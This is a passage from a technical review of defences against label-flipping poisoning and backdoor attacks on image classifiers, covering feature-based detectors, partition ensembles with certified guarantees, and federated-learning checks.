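| Truck to deer, no defence | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer, class centres | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat, no defence | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat, class centres | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

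The class-centre test deleted about 6% of the data and did better on every measure. Against the truck attack, SPECTRE had to discard 8,555 good images to catch 90% of the flips, compared with 69 for the class-centre test. SPECTRE is much more efficient when given the attacker's target class. On dogs and cats, it then caught 83% of the flips while discarding 1,739 good images, which is roughly competitive.

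The defender can choose how many images to delete without knowing how many labels are wrong, but this requires both tests. The neighbour test has a natural threshold of 0.5, where half of an image's neighbours disagree with its label, and it flagged 2,981 images in the truck attack. The defender then uses the class-centre test to choose which 2,981 images to delete. A threshold of 0.5 on the class-centre scores would have flagged too few images to be useful, since the version without trimming flagged only 61.

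Running all the images through the small DINOv2 took 8% as long as training the classifier. SPECTRE needs a full training run before it can score anything, so with retraining included it took about twice as long as training the classifier once.

### Pairs of classes that look alike

The truck-to-deer result is the most favourable of four. Before running the attacks, Dey and Islam counted the images in each class that an attacker could relabel as each other class while keeping the neighbour score at or below 0.5. They call these images the stealthy pool. The pool was empty for truck-to-deer and held 265 images for dog-to-cat.

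| Attack | Stealthy pool | Average precision of class-centre test | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | 0 | 0.976 | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| Car to truck | 72 | 0.789 | 99.4% | 24.6% |
| Cat to dog | 82 | 0.786 | 94.4% | 24.4% |
| Dog to cat | 265 | 0.727 | 94.7% | 24.3% |

About a quarter of the attack's effect remains on the three harder pairs. For dogs and cats, some of that is ordinary confusion, because a classifier trained on correct labels also classifies 6.1% of the dogs with the trigger as cats.

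Of the 90 possible pairs, 29 have an empty pool, but Dey and Islam trained models for only one of them. An empty pool may well mean that the defence will work, but the only evidence is that one case. A defender also couldn't compute the pool before cleaning the data, because doing so requires the correct labels.

### A better detection score can leave a less safe model

Dey and Islam also ran confident learning, which relies on a classifier's predictions, on the same DINOv2 features, and used it to delete the same number of images as the class-centre test. Confident learning had the higher AUROC on dogs and cats, 0.959 against 0.951, and a slightly higher one on cars and trucks. But on dogs and cats, the backdoor still worked 67.3% of the time in the model retrained after confident learning, compared with 25.7% after the class-centre test, so a defender choosing by AUROC would have picked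 the worse defence.

This can happen because AUROC depends on the whole ranking, while a defender deletes only the images at the top. Suppose a detector ranks 2,000 clean images as the most suspicious, followed by all 1,500 flipped ones. Every flipped image outranks 46,500 of the 48,500 clean ones, so the AUROC is 0.959. Another detector ranks 1,400 flipped images first and the other 100 last, for an AUROC of 0.933. If the defender deletes 2,000 images, the first detector removes no flips and the second removes 1,400.

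Average precision puts more weight on the top of the ranking, and it did favour the class-centre test, by 0.727 to 0.353. But it isn't reliable either. In the truck attack, the backdoor worked 51.3% of the time after confident learning and 8.6% after the neighbour test, though the two had similar average precision (0.584 and 0.614). Some flips probably matter more to the backdoor than others, and neither measure accounts for that.

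Dey and Islam also report smaller reversals among their own tests. Trimming the class centres raised average precision on dogs and cats from 0.673 to 0.727, but attack success also rose, from 23.0% to 25.7%. The rise in attack success is about the size of the normal variation between training runs, so it's weak evidence by itself. The confident-learning gap is far too large for that variation to explain.

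### An attacker who knows the test

In another experiment, the attacker had the defender's encoder and scoring code, and chose the most useful flips among those that stayed below a given suspicion score. When the attacker was evading the class-centre test on dogs and cats, that test found 1.4% of the flips. The neighbour test, which had lower average precision against the ordinary attack, found 58.5% of the same flips. The neighbour test is also harder to evade. At one stealth setting, the attacker could find 579 flips that stayed below the limit for the class-centre test, but only 5 for the neighbour test.

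The results from the retrained models are less alarming. When the attacker evaded the class-centre test and the defender used that test to delete 5% of the data, the backdoor worked 24.2% of the time, about the same as the 24.3% when the attacker ignored the defence. When the attacker evaded the neighbour test and the defender used it, the backdoor worked 13.8% of the time. Even with no deletions, attack success would have been only four or five points higher, because evading the tests ruled out many of the flips that made the attack strong.

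A more capable attacker might do better. This attacker chose which labels to flip but not what to change them to, and didn't rerun FLIP's search with stealth taken into account.

Switching to a test that the attacker hadn't prepared for made little difference to attack success. Against the flips designed to evade the class-centre test, the neighbour test caught 45.0% and the class-centre test 28.4%, but attack success in the two retrained models differed by only two percentage points. Dey and Islam conclude that removing more poison eventually stops helping. I think that conclusion is too strong, because it rests on two catch rates below 50%, on one pair of classes, against an already weakened attack. In the ordinary truck attack, removing the last few flips was well worthwhile. The neighbour test caught 91.3% of the flips, and the backdoor still worked 8.6% of the time. The untrimmed class-centre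 test caught more than 98% with the same number of deletions, and the backdoor worked 0.4% of the time.

### Beyond one dataset and one attack

These results all come from CIFAR-10, one kind of classifier, one attack and one number of flips. A second trigger worked only 32.4% of the time even without a defence, so it wasn't a useful test. FLIP is also designed for a narrow goal, and flips meant to lower overall accuracy may leave different traces.

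CIFAR-10 favours DINOv2, which learned from similar web images. A vote among nearest neighbours in DINOv2's features classifies 96.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. DINOv2 might group medical scans or factory parts much less well, but Dey and Islam didn't test this.

*Securing Contrastive mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition against Adversarial Label Flipping*, presented at a conference in 2024, provides some evidence from a very different kind of data, radar recordings of six hand movements such as pushing, pulling and sliding left. The method uses no pretrained encoder. For the first few passes through the data, the network learns without labels by contrastive learning, which pulls together the features of two versions of the same recording and pushes apart those of different recordings. The method then takes a vote among each recording's 250 nearest neighbours and keeps the recordings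 whose assigned labels best fit the votes. The network continues training on those labels, and the method repeats the selection as the features improve.

With the defence, accuracy stayed above 90% against all the attacks in the study when 40% of the labels were flipped. These attacks included random flips and fixed ones, such as swapping "push" and "pull". Without the defence, flipping 20% of the labels at random cut accuracy to around 70%. The defence needs no trusted data and did no harm when all the labels were correct.

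Accuracy was still above 90% with 80% of the labels flipped at random. This is plausible because, with six classes, the correct label keeps a 20% share and each of the five wrong ones gets 16%, so the correct label remains the most common. If the attacker instead uses fixed flips, such as always swapping "push" with "pull", the two labels tie once half are flipped. Consistent with this, fixed flips did more damage to the defended system than random ones.

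The radar study tests deliberate label flipping more directly than FLIP does, but it provides less evidence on whether the choice of features matters. It doesn't test the same selection method on features trained with the flipped labels, or report how many flips the method caught. Several other changes to the training could also explain part of the improvement.

### Do autoencoder codes group images by class?

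The neighbour and class-centre tests work only if images of the same class have similar codes, and training to rebuild pixels doesn't reward that. A brown dog and a brown cat on the same lawn share many pixel values, while a black dog in the snow shares few with either.

Much of the recent evidence concerns masked autoencoders, which see part of an image and learn to fill in the rest. *From Pixels to Components* (2025) explains that when the visible parts are enough to fill in the hidden ones, the information they share is likely to be colour or texture, not the object's class. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, a simple classifier using a masked autoencoder's features was right only 41.7% of the time, or 50.7% with the best amount of masking.

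Fuller, Lowe and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Swingers*, compare encoders of the same size trained on the ImageNet photos without labels. A vote among nearest neighbours gave the correct class 48% of the time with a standard masked autoencoder, 56% with an improved autoencoder, and 61%, 73% and 78% with three recent self-supervised methods that aren't autoencoders. The training recipes also differed, so the method may not explain the whole gap.

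By these numbers, a defender who flagged every label that disagrees with the vote would wrongly flag roughly 52% of the correct labels with the standard autoencoder and 22% with the best of the other encoders. *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (2021), which uses such votes to find wrong labels, likewise warns that the votes may be unreliable when the features are poor.

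The gap has some theoretical support. *The Power of Contrast for Feature Learning* (2021) proves that contrastive learning has an advantage over autoencoders and GANs in a simplified setting with linear encoders. A linear autoencoder amounts to principal component analysis, and the directions it keeps may be unrelated to the classes.

The gap can also be small. In *Skin Lesion Phenotyping via Nested Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2025), neighbour votes on four sets of skin images were right 80.9% of the time on average with masked autoencoder features and 82.2% with DINOv2 features. Those tasks had only two classes, which leaves less room for accuracy to differ between features.

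Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits*, come closest to the comparison a defender needs. They compare the distance from an image to the nearest one with the same label, m₌, and to the nearest one with a different label, m≠:

s = m≠² / (m₌² + m≠²)

A low score is suspicious. If the nearest image with the same label is 0.3 away and the nearest with a different label is 0.1 away, s is 0.1.

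They trained four encoders without labels on STL-10, a set of photos in ten classes, after adding random label errors, near-duplicates and irrelevant images. Average precision for finding the label errors was 0.248 with DINO (the predecessor of DINOv2), 0.177 with a masked autoencoder, 0.158 with SimCLR and 0.035 with BYOL. Guessing would give about 0.03. The autoencoder beat two of the three methods that don't reconstruct pixels, so avoiding pixel reconstruction didn't guarantee better features.

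The data used to train the encoder mattered more than the method. Training DINO on ImageNet instead of the 5,000 STL-10 photos raised its average precision from 0.248 to 0.695. This advantage depends on ImageNet being similar to the dataset being checked. On a set of 656 skin photos, DINO scored 0.348 after training on those photos and 0.367 after training on ImageNet. For more unusual images, a general encoder can be the worse choice. In *Domain-Specific Self-Supervised Learning for Cuneiform Sign Representation* (2026), neighbour votes over 218 classes of signs were right 7.8% of the time with a masked autoencoder trained on ImageNet and 16.3% with one trained on cuneiform, though both rates are far too low for checking labels.

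Gröger and colleagues used random errors, not ones chosen by an attacker, and didn't test an ordinary autoencoder with a short latent code. A direct comparison between such codes and self-supervised features on deliberately flipped labels is hard to find. Without one, a sensible way to use an autoencoder is to apply it to features that already group images well, as Marks and colleagues did with CLIP.

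## Do ensembles resist label flipping?

An ensemble of classifiers can resist label flipping, and some designs come with a proof of how many flips it would take to change an answer. The proven number is usually small, around 1% of the labels or less. There is much less evidence that an ensemble of detectors helps. A vote among detectors helps only if they use the labels and make different mistakes, and combining an autoencoder, a GAN and a clustering method does not guarantee either.

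### When three detectors vote

Suppose three detectors each catch 80% of the flipped labels and wrongly flag 10% of the correct ones, and their mistakes are independent. The defender removes an example if at least two detectors flag it. Recall is then the chance that all three catch a flip plus the chance that exactly two do:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

Replacing 0.8 with 0.1 and 0.2 with 0.9 in the same sum gives a false-alarm rate of 2.8%. The table shows the results of this and other voting rules for the earlier example of 50,000 training images with 1,500 flipped labels.

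| Rule | Recall | False alarms | Flips caught | Good images lost | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 80.0% | 10.0% | 1,200 | 4,850 | 20% |
| All three must flag | 51.2% | 0.1% | 768 | 49 | 94% |
| At least two must flag | 89.6% | 2.8% | 1,344 | 1,358 | 50% |
| Any one may flag | 99.2% | 27.1% | 1,488 | 13,144 | 10% |

Majority voting has higher recall and fewer false alarms than a single detector. If any one detector is enough to flag an example, the ensemble catches nearly every flipped label, but the defender loses more than a quarter of the good data.

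These gains depend on the detectors being independent. If all three flag the same examples, every rule gives 80% and 10% again. Real detectors probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose all three miss the same 10% of the flips, perhaps because these are dogs that look a lot like cats, and each detector independently catches eight ninths of the rest. Each still has a recall of 80%, but a majority vote catches only 86.9% of the flips, and no voting rule can catch more than 90%.

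An attacker can get more flips past an ensemble by looking for ones that many of its detectors miss. This is harder when the detectors use different tests. When Dey and Islam's attacker chose flips to evade the class-centre test, the neighbour test still found more than half of them.

Detectors such as a plain autoencoder or an ordinary discriminator ignore the label. Voting can't help them find flipped labels, because any combination of their scores ignores the label too. If labels are flipped at random and three such detectors each independently flag 10% of the examples, a majority vote flags 2.8% of both the clean and the flipped examples. Flagging every example that at least one detector flags raises both rates to 27.1%.

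Adding label-blind detectors to a good one can even do harm. Take a clustering method that catches 80% of the flips with 10% false alarms, and give it two partners, a plain autoencoder and an ordinary discriminator, that each flag a random 10% of the data. At least one partner flags a given example 19% of the time, and both do 1% of the time. The majority's recall is therefore

0.8 × 0.19 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.154

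The clustering method finds most of the flips, but its partners outvote it.

Averaging the scores does less damage than voting. If all three scores follow bell curves of equal width, including the two uninformative ones in the average lowers recall from 80% to about 48% at the same false-alarm rate. Three independent detectors, each as good as the clustering method, would reach about 99% recall. A defender who wants an autoencoder in the ensemble would therefore do better with one that uses the label, such as the class-wise autoencoders of Marks and colleagues.

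### Tests of combined detectors

None of the studies discussed so far tests an autoencoder, a GAN and a clustering method together on flipped labels. Razmi and Xiong tested an autoencoder combined with a classifier, but the autoencoder alone missed the flips. Mehlman and colleagues clustered an autoencoder's codes, and LABOR compared clusters with a classifier's predictions, but both methods were tested on backdoors with an added trigger.

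A convincing test of the full combination would compare it with each of its parts and an ordinary classifier, and have every method remove the same number of examples. Otherwise the combination could catch more flips just by removing more data.

Hybrid detectors for network security resemble detectors of flipped labels, but they look for attacks in network traffic. *A robust semi-supervised hybrid ensemble for Network Intrusion Detection System (NIDS)* (Fitriani and Setiarini, 2025) combines an autoencoder, an isolation forest and a self-training classifier. The isolation forest looks for records that a few random splits can separate from the rest. The self-training classifier learns from a small labelled set and then labels the remaining data itself. Only 10% of the training records kept their labels. The system rescales the three models' scores to between 0 and 1, averages them, and flags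 a record if the average is above a threshold.

| Model | Recall | False alarms | Recall under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 86.4% | 8.4% | about 80% |
| Isolation forest | 99.8% | 51.0% | 100% |
| Self-training classifier | 99.0% | 0.6% | 74.8% |
| Average of all three | 99.1% | 0.6% | 88.1% |

Without an attack, the ensemble's F1-score was 99.24%, barely above the self-training classifier's 99.15%. The ensemble helped more under attack, but much of the gain probably came from the isolation forest, which flags half of all normal traffic. Fitriani and Setiarini give no false-alarm rates for the attacked data. On a separate test set, the ensemble's accuracy was only 75%.

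The attack changed malicious records at test time to make them look normal. It did not change the training labels, so this experiment does not test resistance to label flipping. Flipped labels might be especially damaging to this design, because the self-training classifier could copy errors from its small labelled set onto the other 90% of the data. The threshold also depends on labels, since Fitriani and Setiarini chose it to maximise the F1-score.

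### One flip, one vote

A partition ensemble limits the damage that each flipped label can do, without trying to find the flipped labels. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced a version for label flipping called semi-supervised deep partition aggregation (SS-DPA).

The defender sorts the training images by their pixel values, ignoring the labels, and assigns them in turn to k parts. A separate classifier trains on the labels in each part. The classifiers then vote on each new image, and a tie goes to the class with the lower number.

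The images are divided into parts without using their labels, so flipping a label can't move any image to another part. It can affect only the classifier that trains on that label. By contrast, in bagging, an older kind of ensemble, each classifier usually trains on a random sample drawn with replacement from the whole dataset, so a single flipped label ends up in the training data of about 63% of the classifiers.

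Splitting the data leaves each classifier with few labels, but label flipping doesn't change the images. SS-DPA therefore trains one self-supervised encoder on all the images, and the k classifiers share its features.

The guarantee follows from counting votes. Suppose 100 classifiers split 65 to 35 in favour of "cat" over "dog". In the worst case, each flip turns one "cat" vote into a "dog" vote, which narrows the gap by two. After 14 flips the vote is still 51 to 49. After 15 it is 50 to 50, and the tie-break decides. In general, the answer can't change until the number of flips exceeds

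(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2, rounded down

Here n₁ is the number of votes for the winner, n₂ is the number for its strongest rival, and t is 1 if a tie goes to the rival and 0 otherwise. In the example, the result is 15 if "cat" wins ties and 14 if "dog" does.

This argument holds regardless of what the attacker knows or how they choose the flips. But it requires that training on the same labels always produce the same classifier, so Levine and Feizi fix the order of the examples and the random seeds.

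The guarantee also applies starting from the attacked labels, which are the only ones a real defender sees. If the vote on the suspect data is 65 to 35 and at most 14 labels are wrong, the correct labels would have produced the same answer. The defender still needs some idea of how many labels could be wrong, and the ensemble can make mistakes even when trained on correct labels.

### How many flips the vote can withstand

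Levine and Feizi measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that the ensemble is guaranteed to classify correctly even if a given number of training labels are flipped. The last column of the table gives the number of flips at which certified accuracy falls to 50%.

| Data | Classifiers | Labels for each | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Median guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
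| MNIST digits | 1,200 | 50 | 80.8% | 95.6% | 485 flips |
| MNIST digits | 3,000 | 20 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 flips |
| CIFAR-10 photos | 50 | 1,000 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 flips |
| CIFAR-10 photos | 1,000 | 50 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 flips |
| Traffic signs | 400 | 98 | 83.6% | 95.8% | 176 flips |

On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of classifiers from 50 to 1,000 raised the guarantee from 25 flipped labels to 392 and lowered accuracy by less than two points. An earlier method by Rosenfeld and colleagues, which in effect averages over many random relabellings of the data, had a guarantee of 175 flipped labels.

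Much of this success comes from the shared encoder. Levine and Feizi also built a version to defend against attackers who can add or remove whole images. In that version, each classifier learns only from its own part of the training data. With 1,000 classifiers, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 44.5%.

The best guarantees cover flips of up to 1.1% of the training labels for MNIST, 0.8% for CIFAR-10 and 0.4% for the traffic signs. The method can never guarantee protection against more flips than half the number of classifiers. Covering the 1,500 flips that Dey and Islam used on CIFAR-10 would take at least 3,000 classifiers, each trained on about 17 labels, and the guarantee would hold only for images on which all of them agreed.

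These are worst-case figures for each image separately. An attacker with 393 flips can't necessarily change half of the answers at once, because different images may require different flips. Levine and Feizi also calculated guarantees rather than running attacks, so the ensemble may resist real attacks much better than guaranteed.

One of their experiments combined a partition ensemble with clustering, and its guarantee was far larger. The task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, using 13,007 training images. K-means sorted the images into two groups without using their labels, and each classifier received a single labelled image. The classifier gave a test image the same label as that image if both were in the same group, and the opposite label otherwise.

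The ensemble classified 95.5% of the test images correctly, and flipping 5,952 of the labels (45.8%) could not change any of its answers. This implies that 12,456 of the classifiers voted one way on which group held the 1s and 551 voted the other way. After 5,952 flips, the vote would still be 6,504 to 6,503. One more flip would swap the names of the two groups, and accuracy would drop from 95.5% to 4.5%.

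This is the majority-label rule with only two clusters. It works here because 1s and 7s form distinct clusters, so the result is a poor guide to problems with many overlapping classes. It does show how well clustering can resist flips when the clusters match the classes.

### How many flips it takes to win a vote

Levine and Feizi's guarantee assumes that one flipped label can change a classifier's vote. That is plausible for a classifier trained on 20 labels but pessimistic for one trained on 5,000. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many flips each classifier can take and uses this to tighten the ensemble's guarantee.

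For example, suppose ten classifiers vote 7 to 3 and the current winner also wins ties. The simple formula guarantees the answer against two flips. But if changing any one vote takes 20 flips, the attacker has to change three votes, which takes 60 flips, so the answer is safe against 59.

In practice, some votes take fewer label flips to change than others. Moving a vote from the winning class to its rival closes the gap by two, while moving it to a third class closes the gap by one but may need fewer flips. Finding the combination that needs the fewest flips is a form of the knapsack problem, and the time to solve it grows with the square of the number of classifiers.

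Calculating the cost of each vote is the harder part. Mohgaonkar and colleagues use the fact that an extremely wide neural network behaves like a kernel method, which makes predictions from the similarities between a new image and the training images. With two classes and a suitable training setting, the prediction is just the sign of

Σ yᵢ Q(t, i)

where yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the label of training image i, and Q(t, i) is its similarity to the test image t. Each label therefore has a weighted vote. The cheapest attack flips the label that contributes most to the current answer, then the next, until the sum changes sign. If 1,000 labels have equal weight and 800 of them support the answer, it takes 301 flips to change it.

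With these tighter calculations, using more classifiers sometimes made the guarantee weaker. On CIFAR-10, one type of ensemble had a median guarantee of 219 flips with 10 classifiers and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, its median guarantee was 356 flips with 12 classifiers and 82 with 1,200.

The comparison uses ensembles built from the same kind of classifier. Levine and Feizi's best guarantees, 392 flips on CIFAR-10 and 645 on MNIST, are still higher. Their median also covers all test images, while Mohgaonkar and colleagues count only images that the ensemble classifies correctly. This makes the newer figures look slightly better.

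More surprisingly, a single model trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of the same kind of model. On CIFAR-10, a single model still had some certified accuracy at 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels, while Levine and Feizi's ensemble of 1,000 classifiers can't guarantee anything beyond 500 flips. On the task with 1s and 7s, a single model still had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% when there were enough flips to reduce that of the best ensemble, which had ten classifiers, to zero.

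The explanation may be similar to gerrymandering, in which a party can win an election by narrowly winning just over half the districts. Suppose 10,000 labels all support the correct answer with equal weight. In a single vote, an attacker needs to flip 5,001 of them. If the defender divides the labels equally among 100 classifiers, the attacker needs to flip only 51 labels in each of 51 classifiers, or 2,601 in total. The attacker's advantage disappears if every classifier has a single label, because the total is 5,001 again.

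Real classifiers don't weigh all labels equally, and some are so unstable that a few flips change their predictions however much data they have. Regularisation makes a model less sensitive to individual labels. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that partitioning did help when they used little regularisation, but that more partitions weakened the guarantee when they used a lot. A defender should therefore compare the ensemble with a robust single model as well as an ordinary, easily poisoned one.

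The exact results apply only to infinitely wide networks. For networks of finite width they are approximate, and the error shrinks as the width grows. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also tried a looser method on ordinary finite networks with few partitions. Accounting for how many flips each classifier could withstand also improved the ensemble's guarantee there. On CIFAR-10, computing the guarantee for one image took about 5 seconds with 50 classifiers and just under 2 minutes with 500.

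### Who gets the suspicious examples?

SS-DPA divides up the examples without regard to which ones an attacker is likely to flip. Mauri, Apolloni and Damiani (2023), in *Robust ML model ensembles via risk-driven anti-clustering of training data*, try to take that risk into account. They train a linear SVM and assign the highest risk to its support vectors, the examples that determine the boundary between classes. They then remove those examples, retrain, assign the next-highest risk to the new support vectors, and so on.

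Mauri and colleagues' ensemble spreads similar risky examples over different classifiers, a method they call anti-clustering. If an attacker flips one label near the boundary, the neighbouring examples belong to other classifiers, which can still learn the correct labels for that region. They found this more robust than a single model or their benchmark ensembles when 6% to 25% of the training set was poisoned. However, their attacker also used a linear SVM to choose labels near the boundary, so the defender was looking for risk where the attacks happened.

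In *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*, Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2025) also tried the opposite, grouping the most suspicious examples together. If all the flipped labels go to one classifier, they can corrupt only that classifier's vote, however many labels were flipped.

Their method scores each example with three indicators:

- its distance from the boundary of a linear SVM
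- its average distances to neighbours with the same label and with the other label, within a group found by clustering
- its distances to the centres of its own class and the other class, which come from k-means

The defender can score an example's risk from 0 to 3 by counting how many indicators flag it, or treat it as risky if any indicator does. The ensemble then either spreads the risky examples evenly across its classifiers or sends those with the highest risk to one classifier.

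Bena and colleagues tested this on Spambase (emails) and Musk2 (molecules). The attacker flipped 2% to 11% of the labels, always from class 1 to class 0, to make the model miss members of class 1. One attack flipped examples near the boundary between classes, and the other flipped examples near the centre of the opposite class. The ensembles had 3 to 33 classifiers.

They first assumed that the defender knew exactly which labels were wrong, to see how well the approach could work at best. The table shows the final model's average recall, which here means the share of class 1 test examples it recognised.

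| Training method | Spambase | Musk2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model, poisoned examples removed | 0.874 | 0.841 |
| Ensemble, poisoned examples sent to one classifier | 0.845 | 0.722 |
| Ensemble, poisoned examples spread evenly | 0.816 | 0.722 |
| Single model, no defence | 0.804 | 0.793 |

If the defender knows which examples are poisoned, deleting them works better than isolating them, because the remaining examples can all train one model. On Musk2, the ensembles did worse than a single model with no defence. That training set has only 1,525 examples, and splitting it apparently hurt performance more than the flipped labels did.

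Bena and colleagues then tried the real indicators, but only on Spambase. Counting flags and sending the riskiest examples to one classifier raised recall by 0.020 over the undefended model. An ensemble that assigned examples by a hash, without risk scores, raised it by 0.014. The difference between the two gains is about three of the roughly 450 target-class emails in the test set. When no more than 5% of the labels were wrong, the risk-based ensembles did slightly worse on average than no defence.

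The any-flag rule lowered recall by 0.468 when combined with sending all risky examples to one classifier. It probably flagged so many clean examples that the other classifiers had too little useful data left. Spreading the same examples evenly across the classifiers avoided this problem and raised recall by 0.011.

Even the small improvement from counting flags may be overstated. Bena and colleagues chose different thresholds for the two attacks, but a real defender wouldn't know which attack to prepare for. They also compared the defences only on recall, which a model can raise by assigning more examples to class 1, including some that don't belong there.

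Assigning examples by risk also loses Levine and Feizi's guarantee, because one flipped label may affect several votes. The flip can move the SVM's boundary or change the distances between an example and its neighbours with the same label, which can alter other examples' risk scores and send them to different classifiers.

### The cost in accuracy and computing time

SS-DPA loses little accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the loss can be larger with other datasets or designs. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) tested the version without a shared encoder on 1.28 million small ImageNet photos in 1,000 classes.

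| Classifiers | Accuracy | Correct class among top 100 | Total training time | Time to classify 50,000 photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 97.0% | 5.3 hours | 15 seconds |
| 3 | 35.9% | 92.7% | 3.7 hours | 29 seconds |
| 9 | 23.6% | 86.9% | 2.9 hours | 59 seconds |
| 16 | 18.3% | 83.2% | 2.9 hours | 119 seconds |

With 16 classifiers, accuracy fell by almost two thirds, and the ensemble could guarantee an answer against at most eight added or removed photos. Accuracy fell less on an easier task, where the correct class only had to be among 100 guesses. A shared encoder would probably also reduce the loss, but Wang and Feizi didn't test one.

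Training took less time as the number of classifiers, k, grew, because Wang and Feizi divided the width of each network's layers by √k. Computation grows roughly with the square of the width, so k narrow networks should take about as much computation as one wide network. Classifying new photos still took longer, partly because the final layer has to handle 1,000 classes and doesn't shrink as quickly as the other layers.

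SS-DPA can also be practical if the classifiers are small. Levine and Feizi's 1,000 classifiers for CIFAR-10 would take 5.5 hours to train on one graphics card at about 20 seconds each, not counting the encoder. The defender can train them in parallel, since no classifier depends on another.

Wang and Feizi suggest choosing the number of classifiers by finding how many examples one classifier needs to reach the desired accuracy. If it needs 5,000 and the dataset has 50,000, the defender can use about ten. In their ImageNet tests, voting improved on a single classifier trained on the same fraction of the data, but not by enough to make up for training each classifier on much less data.

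*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) gives a theoretical reason to accept this trade-off. If its conjecture is true, a partition ensemble whose classifiers learn from as few examples as possible comes within a constant factor of the best possible robustness. A single model could still do better, as one did in the experiments by Mohgaonkar and colleagues, because a constant factor leaves room for large differences and the conjecture concerns attackers who can do more than flip labels.

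An ensemble can also stop attacks much larger than its guarantee covers. Wang and Feizi added a black square to some training photos and changed their labels to one target class. With 1,281 poisoned photos and a one-pixel square, the backdoor worked 67.4% of the time on a single model but 0.4% of the time on an ensemble of 16. Each classifier in the ensemble trained on only about 80 of the poisoned photos, which was apparently too few to learn such a small trigger.

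When the square was 16 pixels wide and 80 photos were poisoned, the backdoor worked 99.5% of the time on the single model and 99.0% on the ensemble. The ensemble helped against this larger trigger only when there were far fewer poisoned photos. With 32, or about two per classifier, it reduced the success rate from 70.3% to 22.5%.

Plain label flips have no trigger for the classifiers to learn, so splitting up the training data may not weaken them as it weakens attacks that use a trigger. If 10% of all labels are wrong, about 10% of the labels in each part will be wrong, and each classifier will have fewer correct examples to offset them.

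## Do these methods work when the data is spread over many clients?

These methods work fairly well when the clients have similar data, but much less well otherwise. In federated learning, the server never receives the clients' examples, so it can only check for flipped labels indirectly, by looking for clients whose model updates seem wrong. Autoencoders, GANs and clustering can all do this, but an honest client with unusual data can look much like an attacker.

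### One round of training

Each round begins when the server sends the current global model to some or all of the clients. Each client trains it on its own examples for a few passes and returns the changed model. The server averages the results, usually giving more weight to clients with more examples. If clients with 1,000, 1,000 and 2,000 examples return 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 for one of the model's parameters, the new value is

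0.25 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.45

The next round starts from the averaged model.

A hostile client can flip its labels and then follow this procedure exactly. *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2022) points out that the attack needs no expertise and adds little computation.

If the defender checks updates instead of examples, even a plain autoencoder might react to flipped labels, because an update depends on the labels as well as the features. But the defender then removes whole clients. With 20 clients holding equal amounts of data, one false alarm discards 5% of the data. Removing a client that flipped a quarter of its labels also discards the three quarters of its data that were labeled correctly.

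### Autoencoders that score updates

*Abnormal Client Behavior Detection in Federated Learning* (2019) runs an autoencoder on the server to find abnormal weight updates. *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning* (2020) excludes every client whose reconstruction error is above the mean for that round. This cutoff adapts to each round, but it always excludes some clients unless all the errors are equal. If ten honest clients have errors spread evenly around the mean, the server excludes about five of them. The paper illustrates two attacks, random noise and updates with reversed signs, which distort an update more crudely than flipped labels do.

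*FedNIA* (2025) applies an autoencoder to the activations that noise produces inside each client's model. It sets the cutoff from the mean and standard deviation of the clients' errors. This kind of cutoff is less wasteful, but it can fail when there are many attackers, because they raise both the mean and the standard deviation. Suppose 40% of the clients are attackers with the same high error. However large that error is, it is at most √(0.6/0.4), or 1.22, standard deviations above the mean. A cutoff two standard deviations above the mean would never catch them, and could catch such a group only if it made up fewer than 20% of the clients.

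Some federated systems also add random noise to the updates to protect privacy, which makes detection harder. *Autoencoder for Detecting Malicious Updates in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Alonso and Alishahi, 2024) tested an autoencoder in this setting on MNIST images with altered pixels, not flipped labels. With strong privacy protection, the autoencoder found 77.7% of the poisoned images on average but also discarded 83.6% of the clean ones, so it caught fewer poisoned images than discarding 83.6% of all images at random would have.

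### Testing each client's model on synthetic images

If the server had a set of correctly labeled images, it could test every client's model on them. A model trained on flipped labels would often disagree with the correct ones. Zafar, Teixeira and Toor (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning Against Poisoning Attacks*, use a conditional generator to make such a test set without any real data. Each round works as follows:

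1. The server sends the global model to the selected clients and keeps a frozen copy.
2. While the clients train, the server trains a generator to produce images that the frozen model assigns to the requested class.
3. The generator produces the same number of images for every class.
4. The server tests each returned model on these images.
5. It rejects the models that score badly and averages the rest.

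For random numbers z and a requested class y, the generator minimises the average of

ℓ(D(G(z|y)), y)

where D is the frozen global model and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss. Zafar and colleagues call D the discriminator, but it never trains and doesn't try to tell real images from generated ones. It is an ordinary classifier, and the images only have to match its idea of each class. De-Pois also uses generated samples, but its generator learns from trusted examples.

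In the experiments, the server picked 10 of 100 clients in each round. The table shows the final accuracy when 30% of all clients flipped their labels.

| Server's rule | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average all the models | 11% | 40% | 47% |
| Keep models above a fixed score | 99% | 88% | 86% |
| Keep models above the median score | 11% | 78% | 78% |
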